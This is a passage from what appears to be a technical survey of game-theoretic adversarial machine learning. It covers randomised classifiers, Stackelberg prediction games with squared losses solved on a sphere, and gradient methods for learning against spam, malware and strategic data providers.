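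In their game, the attacker receives a reward $R(v)$ for attack $v$, minus a penalty $c$ if caught. If the defender flags $v$ with probability $\pi(v)$, the attacker's expected payoff is $R(v)-c\,\pi(v)$. At equilibrium, every attack in use must have the same expected payoff, so the defender has to flag the more rewarding ones more often. Suppose $c=10$, the attacker uses three attacks with rewards 2, 5 and 9, and the defender never flags the first. The defender must then flag the other two with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. It can do this by choosing a reward threshold at random and flagging every attack above it, so that it flags both with probability 0.3, only the most rewarding attack with probability 0.4, and nothing with probability 0.3.

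The defender sometimes flags an attack and sometimes doesn't only if the expected gain from catching an attacker equals the expected loss from flagging an innocent user. This condition determines the attacker's probabilities. The attacker therefore imitates the frequencies of normal behaviour, but only among the most rewarding attacks.

*A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) reports that in work by Vorobeychik and Li, the best policy tended to be either to randomise uniformly or not to randomise at all. In the game of Dritsoula and colleagues, by contrast, the probabilities are usually uneven because they depend on the gaps between rewards. The equilibrium classifiers of Roussillon and Loiseau are also random mixes of threshold classifiers.

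This result depends on the attacker keeping the reward even when caught. That assumption is reasonable for a malicious app that earns money before the store removes it. As Dritsoula and colleagues acknowledge, it does not fit a filter that blocks spam before anyone reads it.

### A distribution over filters

Samuel Rota Bulò, Battista Biggio and colleagues, in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, started from the Nash prediction game of 2012 instead. The learner now chooses the parameters $\alpha$ of a probability distribution over weight vectors, and the data generator chooses the parameters $\beta$ of a distribution over changed samples. Each minimises its expected cost:

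$$\bar\theta_L(\alpha,\beta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\theta_L(w,\dot x)\big],\qquad \bar\theta_G(\alpha,\beta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\theta_G(w,\dot x)\big],\qquad w\sim p_\alpha,\quad \dot x\sim q_\beta.$$

The players still move simultaneously, so the solution is again a Nash equilibrium, now in the parameters.

In the version for support vector machines, every weight and every feature of every message has its own normal distribution, and each player chooses the means and standard deviations. The learner uses the hinge loss, and the data generator uses its mirror image, $\max(0,1+yz)$. As written, the data generator's loss applies to both classes, so it also gains when the filter blocks legitimate mail, whereas the sender in the 2012 game wanted that mail delivered.

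### Existence, uniqueness and computation

Rota Bulò and colleagues proved that an equilibrium exists if the sets of allowed parameters are non-empty, compact and convex, both players' expected costs are continuous, and each player's cost is quasi-convex in that player's own parameters. A function is quasi-convex if the points where it is below any given level form a convex set.

These conditions are looser than those of 2012, which required strongly convex penalties and twice differentiable losses. They allow the ordinary hinge loss, which has a kink. A normally distributed weight equals $\mu+\sigma\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is a standard normal variable. This is linear in $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so an objective that is convex in the weights is also convex in the means and standard deviations.

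For uniqueness, they used Rosen's criterion again. Averaging over a normal distribution smooths the kink in the hinge loss, so the expected loss has the required second derivatives. The equilibrium is unique if the expected penalties are strongly convex, the expected losses are convex in each player's own parameters, and

$$(\rho_L\lambda_L+m_L)(\rho_G\lambda_G+m_G)>\tau.$$

Here $\lambda_L$ and $\lambda_G$ are the smallest curvatures of the expected penalties, and $m_L$ and $m_G$ are those of the expected losses. The number $\tau$ limits how quickly the slope of each player's loss can change with the other player's parameters.

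Unlike the 2012 theorem, this one does not require the two losses to have equal second derivatives. The earlier proof used that requirement to cancel terms that grow with the weights and features. These terms now count towards $\tau$, so the new condition may require stronger penalties. A supplement to the paper gives another version of the theorem, which restores the requirement of equal second derivatives and generalises the 2012 bound.

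The support vector machine they tested satisfies neither version because its constant $b$ is not penalised. Fixing $b$ at zero or adding a small penalty would remove this obstacle. They kept the original form because they had doubts about enforcing uniqueness.

To find an equilibrium, they used the modified extragradient method of 2012, applied to means and standard deviations. The expected hinge loss has no known closed form, so they treated the shortfall $1-y(w^\top\dot x+b)$ as normally distributed, which is reasonable when there are many features. If the shortfall has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected loss is

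$$h(\mu,\sigma)=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-\mu^2/(2\sigma^2)}+\mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A message with a margin of exactly 1 has $\mu=0$. Its loss is 0 without randomness and about 0.2 when $\sigma=0.5$.

The paper concludes from the existence conditions alone that this method converges, which is probably a slip. The method's guarantee requires a monotone game, and the equilibria of a monotone game always form a convex set. The one-message game satisfies the existence conditions if each player puts all its probability on one action, but its three separate equilibria do not form a convex set, so it is not monotone.

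### Tests on digits, spam and PDF malware

Rota Bulò and colleagues compared their filter with an ordinary support vector machine, the Nash support vector machine and the worst-case support vector machine for invariances. All were linear. They trained each on 1,000 examples, tuned it on another 1,000 and averaged the results over five repetitions.

| Task | Data | Features | Attacker's changes |
|---|---|---|---|
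| Digits 1 and 3, digits 6 and 7 | MNIST images of handwritten digits | 784 pixel values | Any change up to a given distance |
| Spam | TREC 2007, 75,419 emails | 1,000 words, present or absent | Add or delete a given number of words |
| PDF malware | 5,993 malicious and 5,951 harmless files | 114 keywords, present or absent | Add keywords only |

Deleting keywords from a malicious PDF could break the attack code. The spam filters were trained on messages from the first 5,000 emails and tested on about 2,000 messages from the next 5,000.

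The simulated attacker knew the classifier perfectly and made the most damaging changes it could, up to a limit that the researchers raised step by step. At each limit, they measured the share of attacks that a filter detected when set to flag 1% of legitimate examples.

Without an attack, all four methods did about equally well on digits and spam. On PDFs, the randomised game and the machine for invariances detected slightly less malware than the other two.

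Under attack, the randomised filter did about as well as the Nash filter on the digits 1 and 3. On 6 and 7, it matched the machine for invariances, which was more robust than the Nash filter. On spam, only the randomised filter and the machine for invariances were more robust than the ordinary machine. On PDFs, the same two were significantly more robust. The paper plots these results as curves and gives no table, so the size of the advantages is hard to state.

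The researchers tested how the filters would cope with a simulated attacker who did not play the equilibrium strategy. But they had tuned every filter, including the ordinary one, to do well on average against this same attack, so the test shows less about attacks that the learner has not foreseen.

They attributed the result on spam to more even weights, which force an attacker to change more words. They left open how this robustness relates to the randomness, but the connection seems weak from their formulas. Both the expected loss $h$ and the penalties rise with $\sigma$, so each player does best with the least randomness allowed, whatever the other player does. The lower limits on the variance were $10^{-6}$ for a weight and $10^{-3}$ for a feature, so the standard deviations at equilibrium are only 0.001 and about 0.03.

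The filter is therefore almost deterministic, so randomisation probably does not explain its lead over the Nash filter. The lead may instead come from the limit that the researchers placed on the mean of each weight, which could by itself make the weights more even. The two games also use different losses.

This preference for little randomness comes from the convex costs. In the example with two detectors, the provider has no option halfway between them, so mixing can help. Mixing might also help a real spammer, whose losses are not convex.

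### Hiding the classifier from the attacker

The usual argument for randomising is that an attacker who does not know which classifier will be used on a message must make more changes to have the same chance of success. In *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, Yang (2018) added randomness to both the training and the use of random forests, which combine many decision trees. Yang found that this made them more robust on spam and intrusion data.

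*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) showed that, with a single feature, a published random classifier can be more accurate than any deterministic one, but only if people adapt to it.

Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, explain how this works when a lender announces that it will use one of two classifiers with equal probability. Suppose acceptance is worth 2 to an unqualified applicant, and faking the features that satisfy either classifier costs 1.5. If the lender used a single known classifier, the applicant would gain 0.5 by cheating. With two, satisfying only one gives a half chance of acceptance, which is worth 1, and satisfying both might cost 3, so the applicant stays honest. If satisfying one costs 0.5 and satisfying both costs 1.8, the applicant satisfies one and is accepted half the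 time. An applicant whom one classifier already accepts may also decide that satisfying the other isn't worth the cost.

Mixing also deters qualified applicants whom a classifier wrongly rejects, so it helps only when most of the applicants it deters are unqualified. Geary and Gouk compared pairs of decision trees with the best single tree on three data sets. The pairs raised accuracy, with both classes weighted equally, by up to 0.13 on card fraud, 0.08 on credit scoring and 0.15 on house prices. These gains are for the cost of cheating that favoured mixing most, and they disappeared when that cost was very low or very high.

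At first, concealing one fixed tree worked at least as well as openly announcing the pair. But on the card data, the concealed tree became less accurate than the pair once applicants had pooled about 100 past decisions, because they could work out which tree was in use but could not predict a new random draw from the pair.

The benefit of hiding a choice can also be small. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) studies a defender who deploys either an ordinary image classifier or one hardened against attacks. The attacker prepares altered images using a substitute model of either kind. For one attack on the ImageNet collection, the defender should use the ordinary model 21.5% of the time, which gives an error rate of 36.07%, compared with 36.41% for openly committing to the hardened model.

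Across nine attacks and two data sets, disclosure raised the error rate in 11 of 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points. Fenaux and colleagues assumed that a defender who discloses its strategy must announce a single choice. In a zero-sum game like theirs, the defender would have lost nothing by announcing the probability of each choice instead.

### Attackers who try again

An attacker who can query a randomised classifier repeatedly may average out the randomness. In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018), a simulated attacker submitted each probe several times and discarded those that got inconsistent answers. This raised its success rate by 16.7% compared with an attacker who ignored the randomness. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (2023) describes attacks that evaded regularly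 changing malware detectors with very little initial information.

An attacker can learn the probabilities by averaging, but not the next draw, and in a mixed equilibrium the attacker already knows the probabilities. Resubmitting the same message is a more serious problem. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that a classifier that catches an example with probability $p$ each time catches all of $N$ independent attempts with probability only $p^N$. At 90% per attempt, the probability of catching all ten of ten attempts is 35%. In the example with two detectors, a text message that only the text detector recognises gets through one time in three. If the spammer sends it five times, the probability that at least one copy gets through is 87%.

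Lucas and colleagues also removed the randomness from three randomised defences for image classifiers by reusing the same random noise for every input. Two remained about as robust as before. With the third, accuracy on attacked images fell from 88% to 67%, but cycling through just three noise patterns restored its full robustness.

A provider can stop a spammer from succeeding by resending the same message if it always gives identical messages the same answer, but the spammer can send slightly different copies. Keeping one detector in place for longer also prevents retries from succeeding by luck, but it gives the spammer time to work out which detector is in use. Randomising is therefore more promising where each attempt is expensive or exposes the attacker, as in a loan application, than in bulk email.

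Randomisation also does not solve the learner's problem over many rounds. In *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) studied a learner who classifies a long sequence of people who adapt. They proved that even if some available classifier makes no mistakes, the worst-case number of mistakes grows at least as fast for randomised learners as the known lower bound for deterministic ones. If no classifier is perfect, the expected number of extra mistakes their randomised method makes, compared with the best fixed classifier, is at most of order $\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds, the same rate as in ordinary online learning. The previous bound was of order $T^{3/4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

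## Squared losses: from a bilevel program to a problem on a sphere, 2018 to 2026

The solvers that Brückner and Scheffer used for their Stackelberg game could stop at a local minimum, so the learner could not be sure of having the best filter. If both players have squared losses and the model is linear, the learner can always find the best solution. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers turned this special case into a least-squares problem on the surface of a sphere, which cut the solving time for a problem with 2,000 features from two hours to less than a second.

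### The provider's response

Each record has features $x_i$, a true label $y_i$ and a label $z_i$ that its provider would like the learner to predict. A wine producer, for example, may want a wine of quality 5 to score 8. The learner commits to a weight vector $w$, and the provider then changes the features to $\dot x_i$. The two costs are

$$\theta_L=\sum_i(w^\top\dot x_i-y_i)^2,\qquad \theta_G=\sum_i\big[(w^\top\dot x_i-z_i)^2+\gamma\|\dot x_i-x_i\|^2\big].$$

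Großhans and colleagues had used similar objectives in their Bayesian game, but the players moved simultaneously and the learner's objective also included a penalty on its weights.

The provider's best response is the same as in that game, with every weight $c_{G,i}$ equal to $1/\gamma$:

$$\dot x_i=x_i-\frac{w^\top x_i-z_i}{\gamma+\|w\|^2}\,w.$$

Multiplying by $w$ and writing $\alpha=\|w\|^2/\gamma$ gives the prediction after the change, and with it the learner's whole problem:

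$$w^\top\dot x_i=\frac{w^\top x_i+\alpha z_i}{1+\alpha},\qquad \min_w\ \sum_i\Big(\frac{w^\top x_i+\alpha z_i}{1+\alpha}-y_i\Big)^2.$$

Larger weights favour the provider, because a smaller change in the features then moves the prediction just as far.

This is a single-level problem, but it is not convex, because $w$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator. For one record with $x=1$, $y=1$, $z=0$ and $\gamma=1$, which is the earlier one-point example without the learner's penalty, the cost is $(w/(1+w^2)-1)^2$. Its minimum is 0.25, at $w=1$, and its maximum is 2.25, at $w=-1$. A descent method that starts at $w=-2$ makes $w$ more and more negative, and the cost never falls below 1.

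### Several learners and one attacker

Spammers and malware authors usually send the same material to many organisations. In *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners*, Tong and co-authors (2018) modelled this as a game in which $K$ learners choose their weights $w_1,\dots,w_K$ at the same time. The attacker sees all of them and chooses one changed data set to use against everybody. If $X$ is the matrix with one record per row and $z$ the vector of targets, the attacker's best response is

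$$\dot X=\Big(\gamma X+z\sum_k w_k^\top\Big)\Big(\gamma I+\sum_k w_kw_k^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

Substituting this into each learner's cost removes the attacker from the problem and leaves a simultaneous game among the learners. That game's Nash equilibria are exactly the equilibria of the original game, in which all the learners lead and the attacker follows.

The inverse matrix contains every learner's weights, which makes the exact costs hard to work with. Tong and co-authors replaced them with a simpler function. If the attacker changes a record with probability $\beta$, learner $k$ minimises

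$$\|Xw_k-y\|^2+\frac{\beta}{\gamma^2}\|z-y\|^2\sum_{j=1}^K(w_j^\top w_k)^2.$$

The second term penalises large weights and also weights that resemble those of the other learners, since one attack can then mislead several of them. Using Rosen's criterion, they proved that this simplified game has exactly one equilibrium if the columns of $X$ are linearly independent. All learners choose the same $w$, the one that minimises

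$$\|Xw-y\|^2+\frac{\beta(K+1)}{2\gamma^2}\,\|z-y\|^2\,\|w\|^4.$$

This is a convex problem that each learner can solve alone.

The step from the exact costs to the simplified ones is weakly justified. Tong and co-authors showed that the simplified cost, plus some constant, is an upper bound on the exact one. But on a bounded set of weights, any continuous function becomes an upper bound on any other if you add a large enough constant, so this does not show that the two games have similar equilibria. In the one-record example with a single learner and $\beta=1$, the simplified problem gives $w=0.59$ and an exact cost of 0.32, compared with the minimum of 0.25, which ordinary least squares happens to find here. Tong and co-authors also argued that the equilibrium solves a worst-case regression problem, but their proof treats the squared length of a sum of two vectors as the sum of their squared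 lengths, which is true only for perpendicular vectors.

They tested the method with five learners predicting wine quality, Boston house prices and scores for how malicious a PDF file looks. Against simulated attacks, the equilibrium model had lower errors than ordinary least squares and two standard methods that penalise large weights, ridge regression and the lasso. Its errors were usually still lower when the learners misjudged the attacker's strength and targets, and overestimating the attacker was safer than underestimating it. Without an attack, the lasso did better on the PDF files.

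### Global solutions by bisection

*Optimal Learning from Verified Training Data* (Bishop, Gerding and Tran-Thanh, 2020) returned to a single learner and gave the first method guaranteed to find the global solution. It considered a learner who pays to verify a small sample of records, trains on it, and then receives data that providers have altered.

They wrote the learner's cost as a fraction $N/D$, with

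$$N=\|Xw+\alpha z-(1+\alpha)y\|^2,\qquad D=(1+\alpha)^2,$$

and searched for its lowest value by guessing. For a guess $q$, let $F(q)$ be the minimum of $N-qD$ over all $w$. If $F(q)$ is negative, some $w$ has a cost below $q$, so the guess is too high. If it is positive, the guess is too low. The search starts with the interval from 0 to $\|y\|^2$, the cost of predicting zero for every record, and halves it each time.

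In the one-record example, the first guess is 0.5. At $w=1$, $N$ is 1 and $D$ is 4, so $N-qD=-1$ and the guess is too high. The next guess is 0.25, for which $F(q)=0$, so 0.25 is the minimum.

Computing $F(q)$ is itself a non-convex problem in $w$ and $\alpha$, with the constraint $\|w\|^2=\gamma\alpha$. Bishop and colleagues solved it with the S-lemma. By this lemma, if a quadratic function $f$ is never negative where another quadratic function $h$ is zero, then under mild conditions on $h$ there is a number $\lambda$ for which $f+\lambda h$ is never negative anywhere. A quadratic function is never negative exactly when a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues, and optimisation under such a condition is a semidefinite program, which is convex.

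For the example, with $q=0.25$ and $\lambda=1$, the lemma corresponds to the identity

$$(w-1-\alpha)^2-\tfrac14(1+\alpha)^2+(w^2-\alpha)=\tfrac12(2w-\alpha-1)^2+\tfrac14(\alpha-1)^2.$$

The right-hand side is never negative. When $\alpha=w^2$, the last bracket on the left is zero, which leaves $N-0.25D$, so no weight can have a loss below 0.25. A descent method does not prove this bound, because it only compares a weight with nearby weights.

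The method in *Optimal Learning from Verified Training Data* (2020) had lower errors than ridge regression and Brückner and Scheffer's single-level program on data about medical insurance charges and red wine. In some experiments it halved the mean squared error. In a published review, one NeurIPS reviewer called the result for what seemed to be the 2011 method "suspiciously bad", but later accepted the researchers' explanation. The NeurIPS committee's main reservation was that the setting seemed narrow.

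### One program instead of thirty

Bisection is slow because each guess requires a new semidefinite program, and a typical run needs about 30 of them. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, removed the guessing. They made the guess a variable $\mu$ and looked for the largest value that the S-lemma can certify:

$$\max_{\mu,\lambda}\ \mu\quad\text{subject to}\quad A-\mu B+\lambda C\ \text{having no negative eigenvalues}.$$

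The matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ represent $N$, $D$ and the constraint that links $w$ to $\alpha$. In the example, the solution is $\mu=0.25$ and $\lambda=1$, and the certificate is the identity above.

They then simplified the program further with a change of coordinates that makes $B$ and $C$ diagonal and leaves $A$ with nonzero entries only on its diagonal and in its last row and column. The condition on eigenvalues then separates into one small inequality per feature and a few others. The result is a second-order cone program, a type of convex problem that is much easier to solve than the semidefinite program. For $d$ features, the work per iteration grows in proportion to $d$ rather than $d^3$.

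The table gives their times in seconds on artificial data with half as many records as features.

| Features | Bisection | One semidefinite program | Cone program | Change of coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 156 | 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 956 | 69 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| 2,000 | 7,496 | 178 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| 6,000 | – | 8,769 | 2.6 | 10.4 |

Wang and colleagues report that, with 2,000 features, the cone program is more than 20,000 times faster than bisection. This excludes the time taken by the change of coordinates, which requires all the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a large matrix. Including that time reduces the factor to about 9,700. At 6,000 features, the change of coordinates takes four times as long as the cone program. The change of coordinates also helps little when most entries of the data are zero.

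### The change of variables

Three of the same researchers found a way around this step with two new co-authors. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, replaced $w$ and $\alpha$ with

$$u=\frac{2w}{\sqrt\gamma\,(1+\alpha)},\qquad t=\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha+1}.$$

Since $\|w\|^2=\gamma\alpha$, the new variables satisfy

$$\|u\|^2+t^2=\frac{4\alpha+(\alpha-1)^2}{(\alpha+1)^2}=1,$$

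so the point $(u,t)$ always lies on a sphere of radius 1. Mapmakers use the same correspondence between a plane and a sphere, called stereographic projection.

The fraction disappears because $w/(1+\alpha)=\tfrac{\sqrt\gamma}{2}u$ and $\alpha/(1+\alpha)=\tfrac12(1+t)$. The prediction after the provider's change is therefore linear in $u$ and $t$, and the learner's problem becomes

$$\min_{u,t}\ \Big\|\frac{\sqrt\gamma}{2}Xu+\frac t2\,z-\Big(y-\frac z2\Big)\Big\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|u\|^2+t^2=1.$$

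The objective is now an ordinary least-squares function, which is convex. The only nonconvex part of the problem is the constraint, because the line segment between two points on a sphere passes through the inside.

In the one-record example, the sphere is a circle and the cost is $(u/2-1)^2$. For $w=1$, $\alpha$ is 1, so $u=2/2=1$ and $t=0$. The new cost is $(\tfrac12-1)^2=0.25$, the same as before. Other weights also keep their costs:

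| Weight $w$ | Point $(u,t)$ | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, −1) | 1 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.25 |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.36 |
| −1 | (−1, 0) | 2.25 |
| none | (0, 1) | 1 |

The learner recovers the original weights from $w=\sqrt\gamma\,u/(1-t)$, which is undefined at $(0,1)$ because $t=1$ there. As the weights grow without limit in any direction, the corresponding point on the sphere approaches $(0,1)$. The providers' penalty for manipulation then becomes almost zero, the predictions approach the providers' targets, and the learner's loss approaches $\|z-y\|^2$.

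Wang and colleagues assumed that the original problem has an optimal $w$ and proved that some other point on the sphere is then at least as good as $(0,1)$. The assumption can fail when providers want the correct labels. Suppose two such providers have records with $x=1$ and labels 1 and −1. With $\gamma=1$, the learner's loss is $2/(1+w^2)$, which keeps falling as $w$ grows, so no $w$ is optimal. An optimal $w$ does exist if some $w$ has a loss below $\|z-y\|^2$, which is likely when providers want labels that are badly wrong.

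### Solving the problem on the sphere

Write $r=(u,t)$ and expand the cost as $r^\top Hr+2g^\top r$ plus a constant. A point on the sphere is a global minimum exactly when some number $\lambda$ satisfies

$$(H+\lambda I)\,r=-g\qquad\text{and}\qquad H+\lambda I\ \text{has no negative eigenvalues}.$$

The equation alone holds at any stationary point, where no small step along the sphere changes the objective to first order. Stationary points include maxima and local minima. The second condition, that $H$ (half the Hessian) plus the multiplier term be positive semidefinite, distinguishes the global minimum from the other stationary points.

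Wang and colleagues tried two existing algorithms. The first, a nested Lanczos method, solves small versions of the problem in the space spanned by $g$, $Hg$, $H^2g$ and so on. It uses the data matrix only to multiply vectors, so it runs faster when many entries are zero. In theory, methods of this kind can come within $\epsilon$ of the minimum objective value in time roughly proportional to $N/\sqrt\epsilon$, where $N$ is the number of nonzero entries. The second is a Newton method that moves along the surface of the sphere, and the researchers acknowledged that it is not guaranteed to reach the global minimum. On data with 15,000 records, 30,000 features and 1% of the entries nonzero, the Lanczos method took 2.4 seconds and the Newton method took 113. The cone program took 1,539 seconds, and more than half of that time was spent on the change of coordinates.

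These guarantees concern the training sample. In *Error Analysis of Spherically Constrained Least Squares Reformulation*, Li and Liu (2024) modelled the data as random and proved that the estimation error, the gap between the resulting learner and the one it is meant to estimate, goes to zero as the amount of data grows. Their experiments agreed closely with the theory. The proof relies on a theorem about matrices of normally distributed numbers, which insurance records do not closely resemble, and it assumes that providers respond as the model describes.

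In *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, Wei and co-authors (2026) proposed a solver based on the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). It keeps two copies of the solution. The first, $r$, can lie anywhere, while the second, $s$, must lie on the sphere, and a vector $v$ accumulates the difference between them. Each round has three steps:

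$$r\leftarrow\Big(H+\frac\rho2I\Big)^{-1}\Big(-g+\frac\rho2(s+v)\Big),\qquad s\leftarrow\frac{r-v}{\|r-v\|},\qquad v\leftarrow v+s-r.$$

The constant $\rho$ sets how heavily the solver penalises differences between the copies. The matrix in the first step never changes, so the solver factorises it once, into a triangular matrix and its transpose. Each later round then needs only two quick triangular solves.

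The gain is largest on extremely sparse data. The next table gives times in seconds for artificial data with 30,000 features, about three of which are nonzero in each record.

| Records | Cone program | Lanczos method | ADMM with factorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 342 | 1.35 | 0.68 |
| 30,000 | 433 | 1.69 | 2.01 |
| 60,000 | 482 | 2.23 | 5.79 |
| 90,000 | 490 | 2.78 | 8.97 |

The new solver is twice as fast as the Lanczos method when there are half as many records as features, but it takes three times as long as the Lanczos method when there are three times as many records as features. The difference in speed also depends on how sparse the data are. For 15,000 records with about 30 nonzero features each, the Lanczos method took 1.05 seconds and the new solver took 26 seconds. With 300 nonzero features each, the times were 6.5 and 63 seconds.

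On data without zeros, the two solvers often took similar times, but the comparison is hard to interpret. For 10,000 records and 10,000 features, the Lanczos method was 32 times faster than the cone program in the 2022 tests but only about twice as fast in the 2026 tests. On the newer computer, the cone program ran three times faster than before, while the Lanczos method ran more than four times slower. Something other than the hardware must have differed, but Wei and co-authors do not discuss it.

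### Does the 2026 solver find the global minimum?

Wei and co-authors say that every point their solver converges to is globally optimal. They prove that it converges to a stationary point, then argue from a theorem on strong duality that every stationary point of this problem is a global minimum. The one-record example contradicts the second step. Its worst point, $(-1,0)$, is stationary with $\lambda=-0.75$, but $H+\lambda I$ has eigenvalues −0.5 and −0.75.

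A solver would be unlikely to settle on a maximum, but a second record can turn this point into a local minimum. Adding a record with $x=0$, $y=2$ and $z=4$ changes the objective on the circle to $(u/2-1)^2+4t^2$. The best point is $(1,0)$, where $w=1$ and the objective is 0.25. At $(-1,0)$, where $w=-1$, the objective is 2.25, and it rises in both directions along the circle. The eigenvalues of $H+\lambda I$ are now −0.5 and 3.25, so the point still fails the test for a global minimum. With $\rho=10$, a start at $(-0.9,0.44)$ and $v=0$, the three steps lead to this local minimum instead of the best point.

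The duality proof is wrong because it allows a multiplier of either sign and never uses the condition on the eigenvalues. In the convergence proof, the update of $v$ increases the function that is supposed to decrease in every round, but a later inequality wrongly treats this increase as a decrease. Convergence may still hold for a large enough $\rho$, as Wei and co-authors note, citing general results on ADMM, but those results would not rule out convergence to a local minimum.

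This problem did not appear in their experiments. On the wine, building and insurance data, the solver's objective value was always within 0.01% of the cone program's, which does have a global guarantee. On one version of the wine problem, the two values matched for every $\rho$ they plotted, from 0.5 to 50. To be certain, a user can compute $\lambda=-r^\top(Hr+g)$ for each solution and test whether $H+\lambda I$ has a negative eigenvalue. If it does, the user can switch to the Lanczos method or the cone program.

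### What the model leaves out

The tests of these single-learner solvers used four real data sets: 1,599 red wines with 11 chemical measurements, 372 residential buildings with 107 features, 1,338 insurance customers with 7, and 52,397 blog posts with 281. No provider is known to have manipulated any of them. The researchers invented the targets, for example by assuming that producers of wines scored below 6 want a score of 6, or that someone wants to make a blog post appear to have five fewer comments. They computed the altered features from the model. The results therefore show how well and how fast the solvers work when providers behave exactly as assumed. The learner must also know $\gamma$ and the target $z_i$ for every training record, although the spam experiments of Brückner and colleagues suggest that such quantities are hard to estimate.

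Squared loss suits predicting prices and quality scores better than filtering spam. If spam has the label 1 and legitimate mail −1, a filter has a loss of 4 whether it gives a spam message a score of 3 and blocks it or a score of −1 and lets it through. A spammer with the target −1 also has a loss of 4 when the score is −3, although the message arrives.

The closed-form response also requires that providers can change features to any value, with a penalty that depends only on the distance moved. In the insurance data, a customer's smoker variable, which should be 0 or 1, could then become 0.6, and a word count in an email could become negative. If the features were limited to realistic values, the simple formula for $\dot x_i$ would no longer hold, and neither would the fraction and the problem on a sphere that are derived from it.

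The learner has no penalty on its weights, unlike in the games of 2011 and 2012. Adding one is not straightforward, because $\|w\|^2$ becomes $\gamma(1+t)/(1-t)$ on the sphere, which is not quadratic. If the model is not linear in the features, a difficulty arises earlier in the derivation, because the provider's best response generally has no closed form.

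## General losses: gradient methods and pessimistic models, 2019 to 2026

Unless the losses are squared and the model is linear, the data generator's best response rarely has a closed form, so the learner must compute numerically how that response changes with the filter. From 2019, researchers used gradient methods to do this. In a second line of work, researchers dropped the assumption that the data generator's problem is convex and tested the resulting filters on real spam and fake reviews. They kept the pessimistic assumption that, when several responses are equally good for the data generator, it chooses the one that is worst for the learner.

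### Differentiating through the best response

If the data generator has a single best response $\dot x^*(w)$ to each filter $w$, the learner's cost depends only on $w$ and can be written as $\Theta(w)=\theta_L(w,\dot x^*(w))$. Changing $w$ affects this cost both directly and through the response.

The learner can compute the second effect without a formula for $\dot x^*$. At a best response, the gradient of the data generator's cost is zero, and it stays zero as $w$ changes and the response follows. Differentiating that condition, as the implicit function theorem allows, gives

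$$\frac{d\dot x^*}{dw}=-H^{-1}B,\qquad \nabla\Theta=\nabla_w\theta_L-B^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_{\dot x}\theta_L,$$

where $H=\nabla^2_{\dot x\dot x}\theta_G$ is the curvature of the data generator's cost and $B=\nabla^2_{\dot xw}\theta_G$ measures how its slope changes with the filter.

In the one-point regression example, ordinary training gives a weight of 0.80. At that weight, the direct part of the gradient is −0.22, so a learner that treats the feature as fixed would raise the weight towards the Nash value of 1.00. The adversary's response adds 0.49, which makes the full gradient 0.26, so a learner that accounts for the response would lower the weight towards the Stackelberg value of 0.642.

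The matrix $H$ has one row for every feature value that the sender can change, so it can have millions of rows. The learner only needs to solve one linear system, not invert $H$. If the transformation cost is a sum over messages, this system splits into a small one for each message.

The formula fails if $H$ has no inverse, which happens when the sender can change a message in some direction without increasing its own loss. It is also inaccurate if the learner has only approximated the best response, and it needs a correction when a limit on the features stops the sender from changing the message further.

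### Unrolling the sender's steps

The learner can instead simulate a sender that improves its data by gradient descent, and differentiate through the simulation. Starting from the original data, the simulated sender takes $T$ steps of size $\eta$:

$$\dot x_t=\dot x_{t-1}-\eta\,\nabla_{\dot x}\theta_G(w,\dot x_{t-1}).$$

Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2019), in *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games*, adapted two ways of doing this from work on tuning neural networks. The forward method updates the derivative $Z_t=d\dot x_t/dw$ alongside the data:

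$$Z_t=(I-\eta H_{t-1})\,Z_{t-1}-\eta B_{t-1},\qquad Z_0=0.$$

The backward method first runs all the steps and stores them. It then works back from the last step with a single vector $\lambda$:

$$\lambda_T=\nabla_{\dot x}\theta_L,\qquad \lambda_{t-1}=(I-\eta H_{t-1})\lambda_t,\qquad \nabla\Theta\approx\nabla_w\theta_L-\eta\sum_{t=1}^T B_{t-1}^\top\lambda_t.$$

Both give the same answer. In the one-point example with $\eta=0.1$, the estimated gradient at $w=0.80$ is 0.03 after one step and 0.259 after five, compared with the exact value of 0.263.

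The table gives the approximate costs of one gradient for a filter with $k$ weights.

| Method | Computation | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit formula | Finding the best response, plus one linear system | A few copies of the changed data |
| Unrolling, backward | $T$ steps forward and $T$ back | $T$ copies |
| Unrolling, forward | $T$ steps, each with $k$ derivative updates | $k$ copies |

Naveiro and Ríos Insua estimate a higher running time for the forward method, proportional to the number of feature values the sender can change, because they compute the whole matrix $H$. But the update only multiplies $H$ by the $k$ columns of $Z$, and automatic differentiation can do that without forming $H$. They measured running times on a problem where the two players had equally many variables, so their measurements cannot show which estimate is more accurate.

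Unrolling with too few steps trains the learner against a sender that has not finished optimizing. If the step size is too large, the simulated sender does not converge. In the one-point example, a step size of 0.1 works only for weights between −3 and 3, because the curvature of the sender's cost grows with $w^2$. If the sender has several best responses, the starting point determines which one the simulation finds, and it may not be the worst for the learner.

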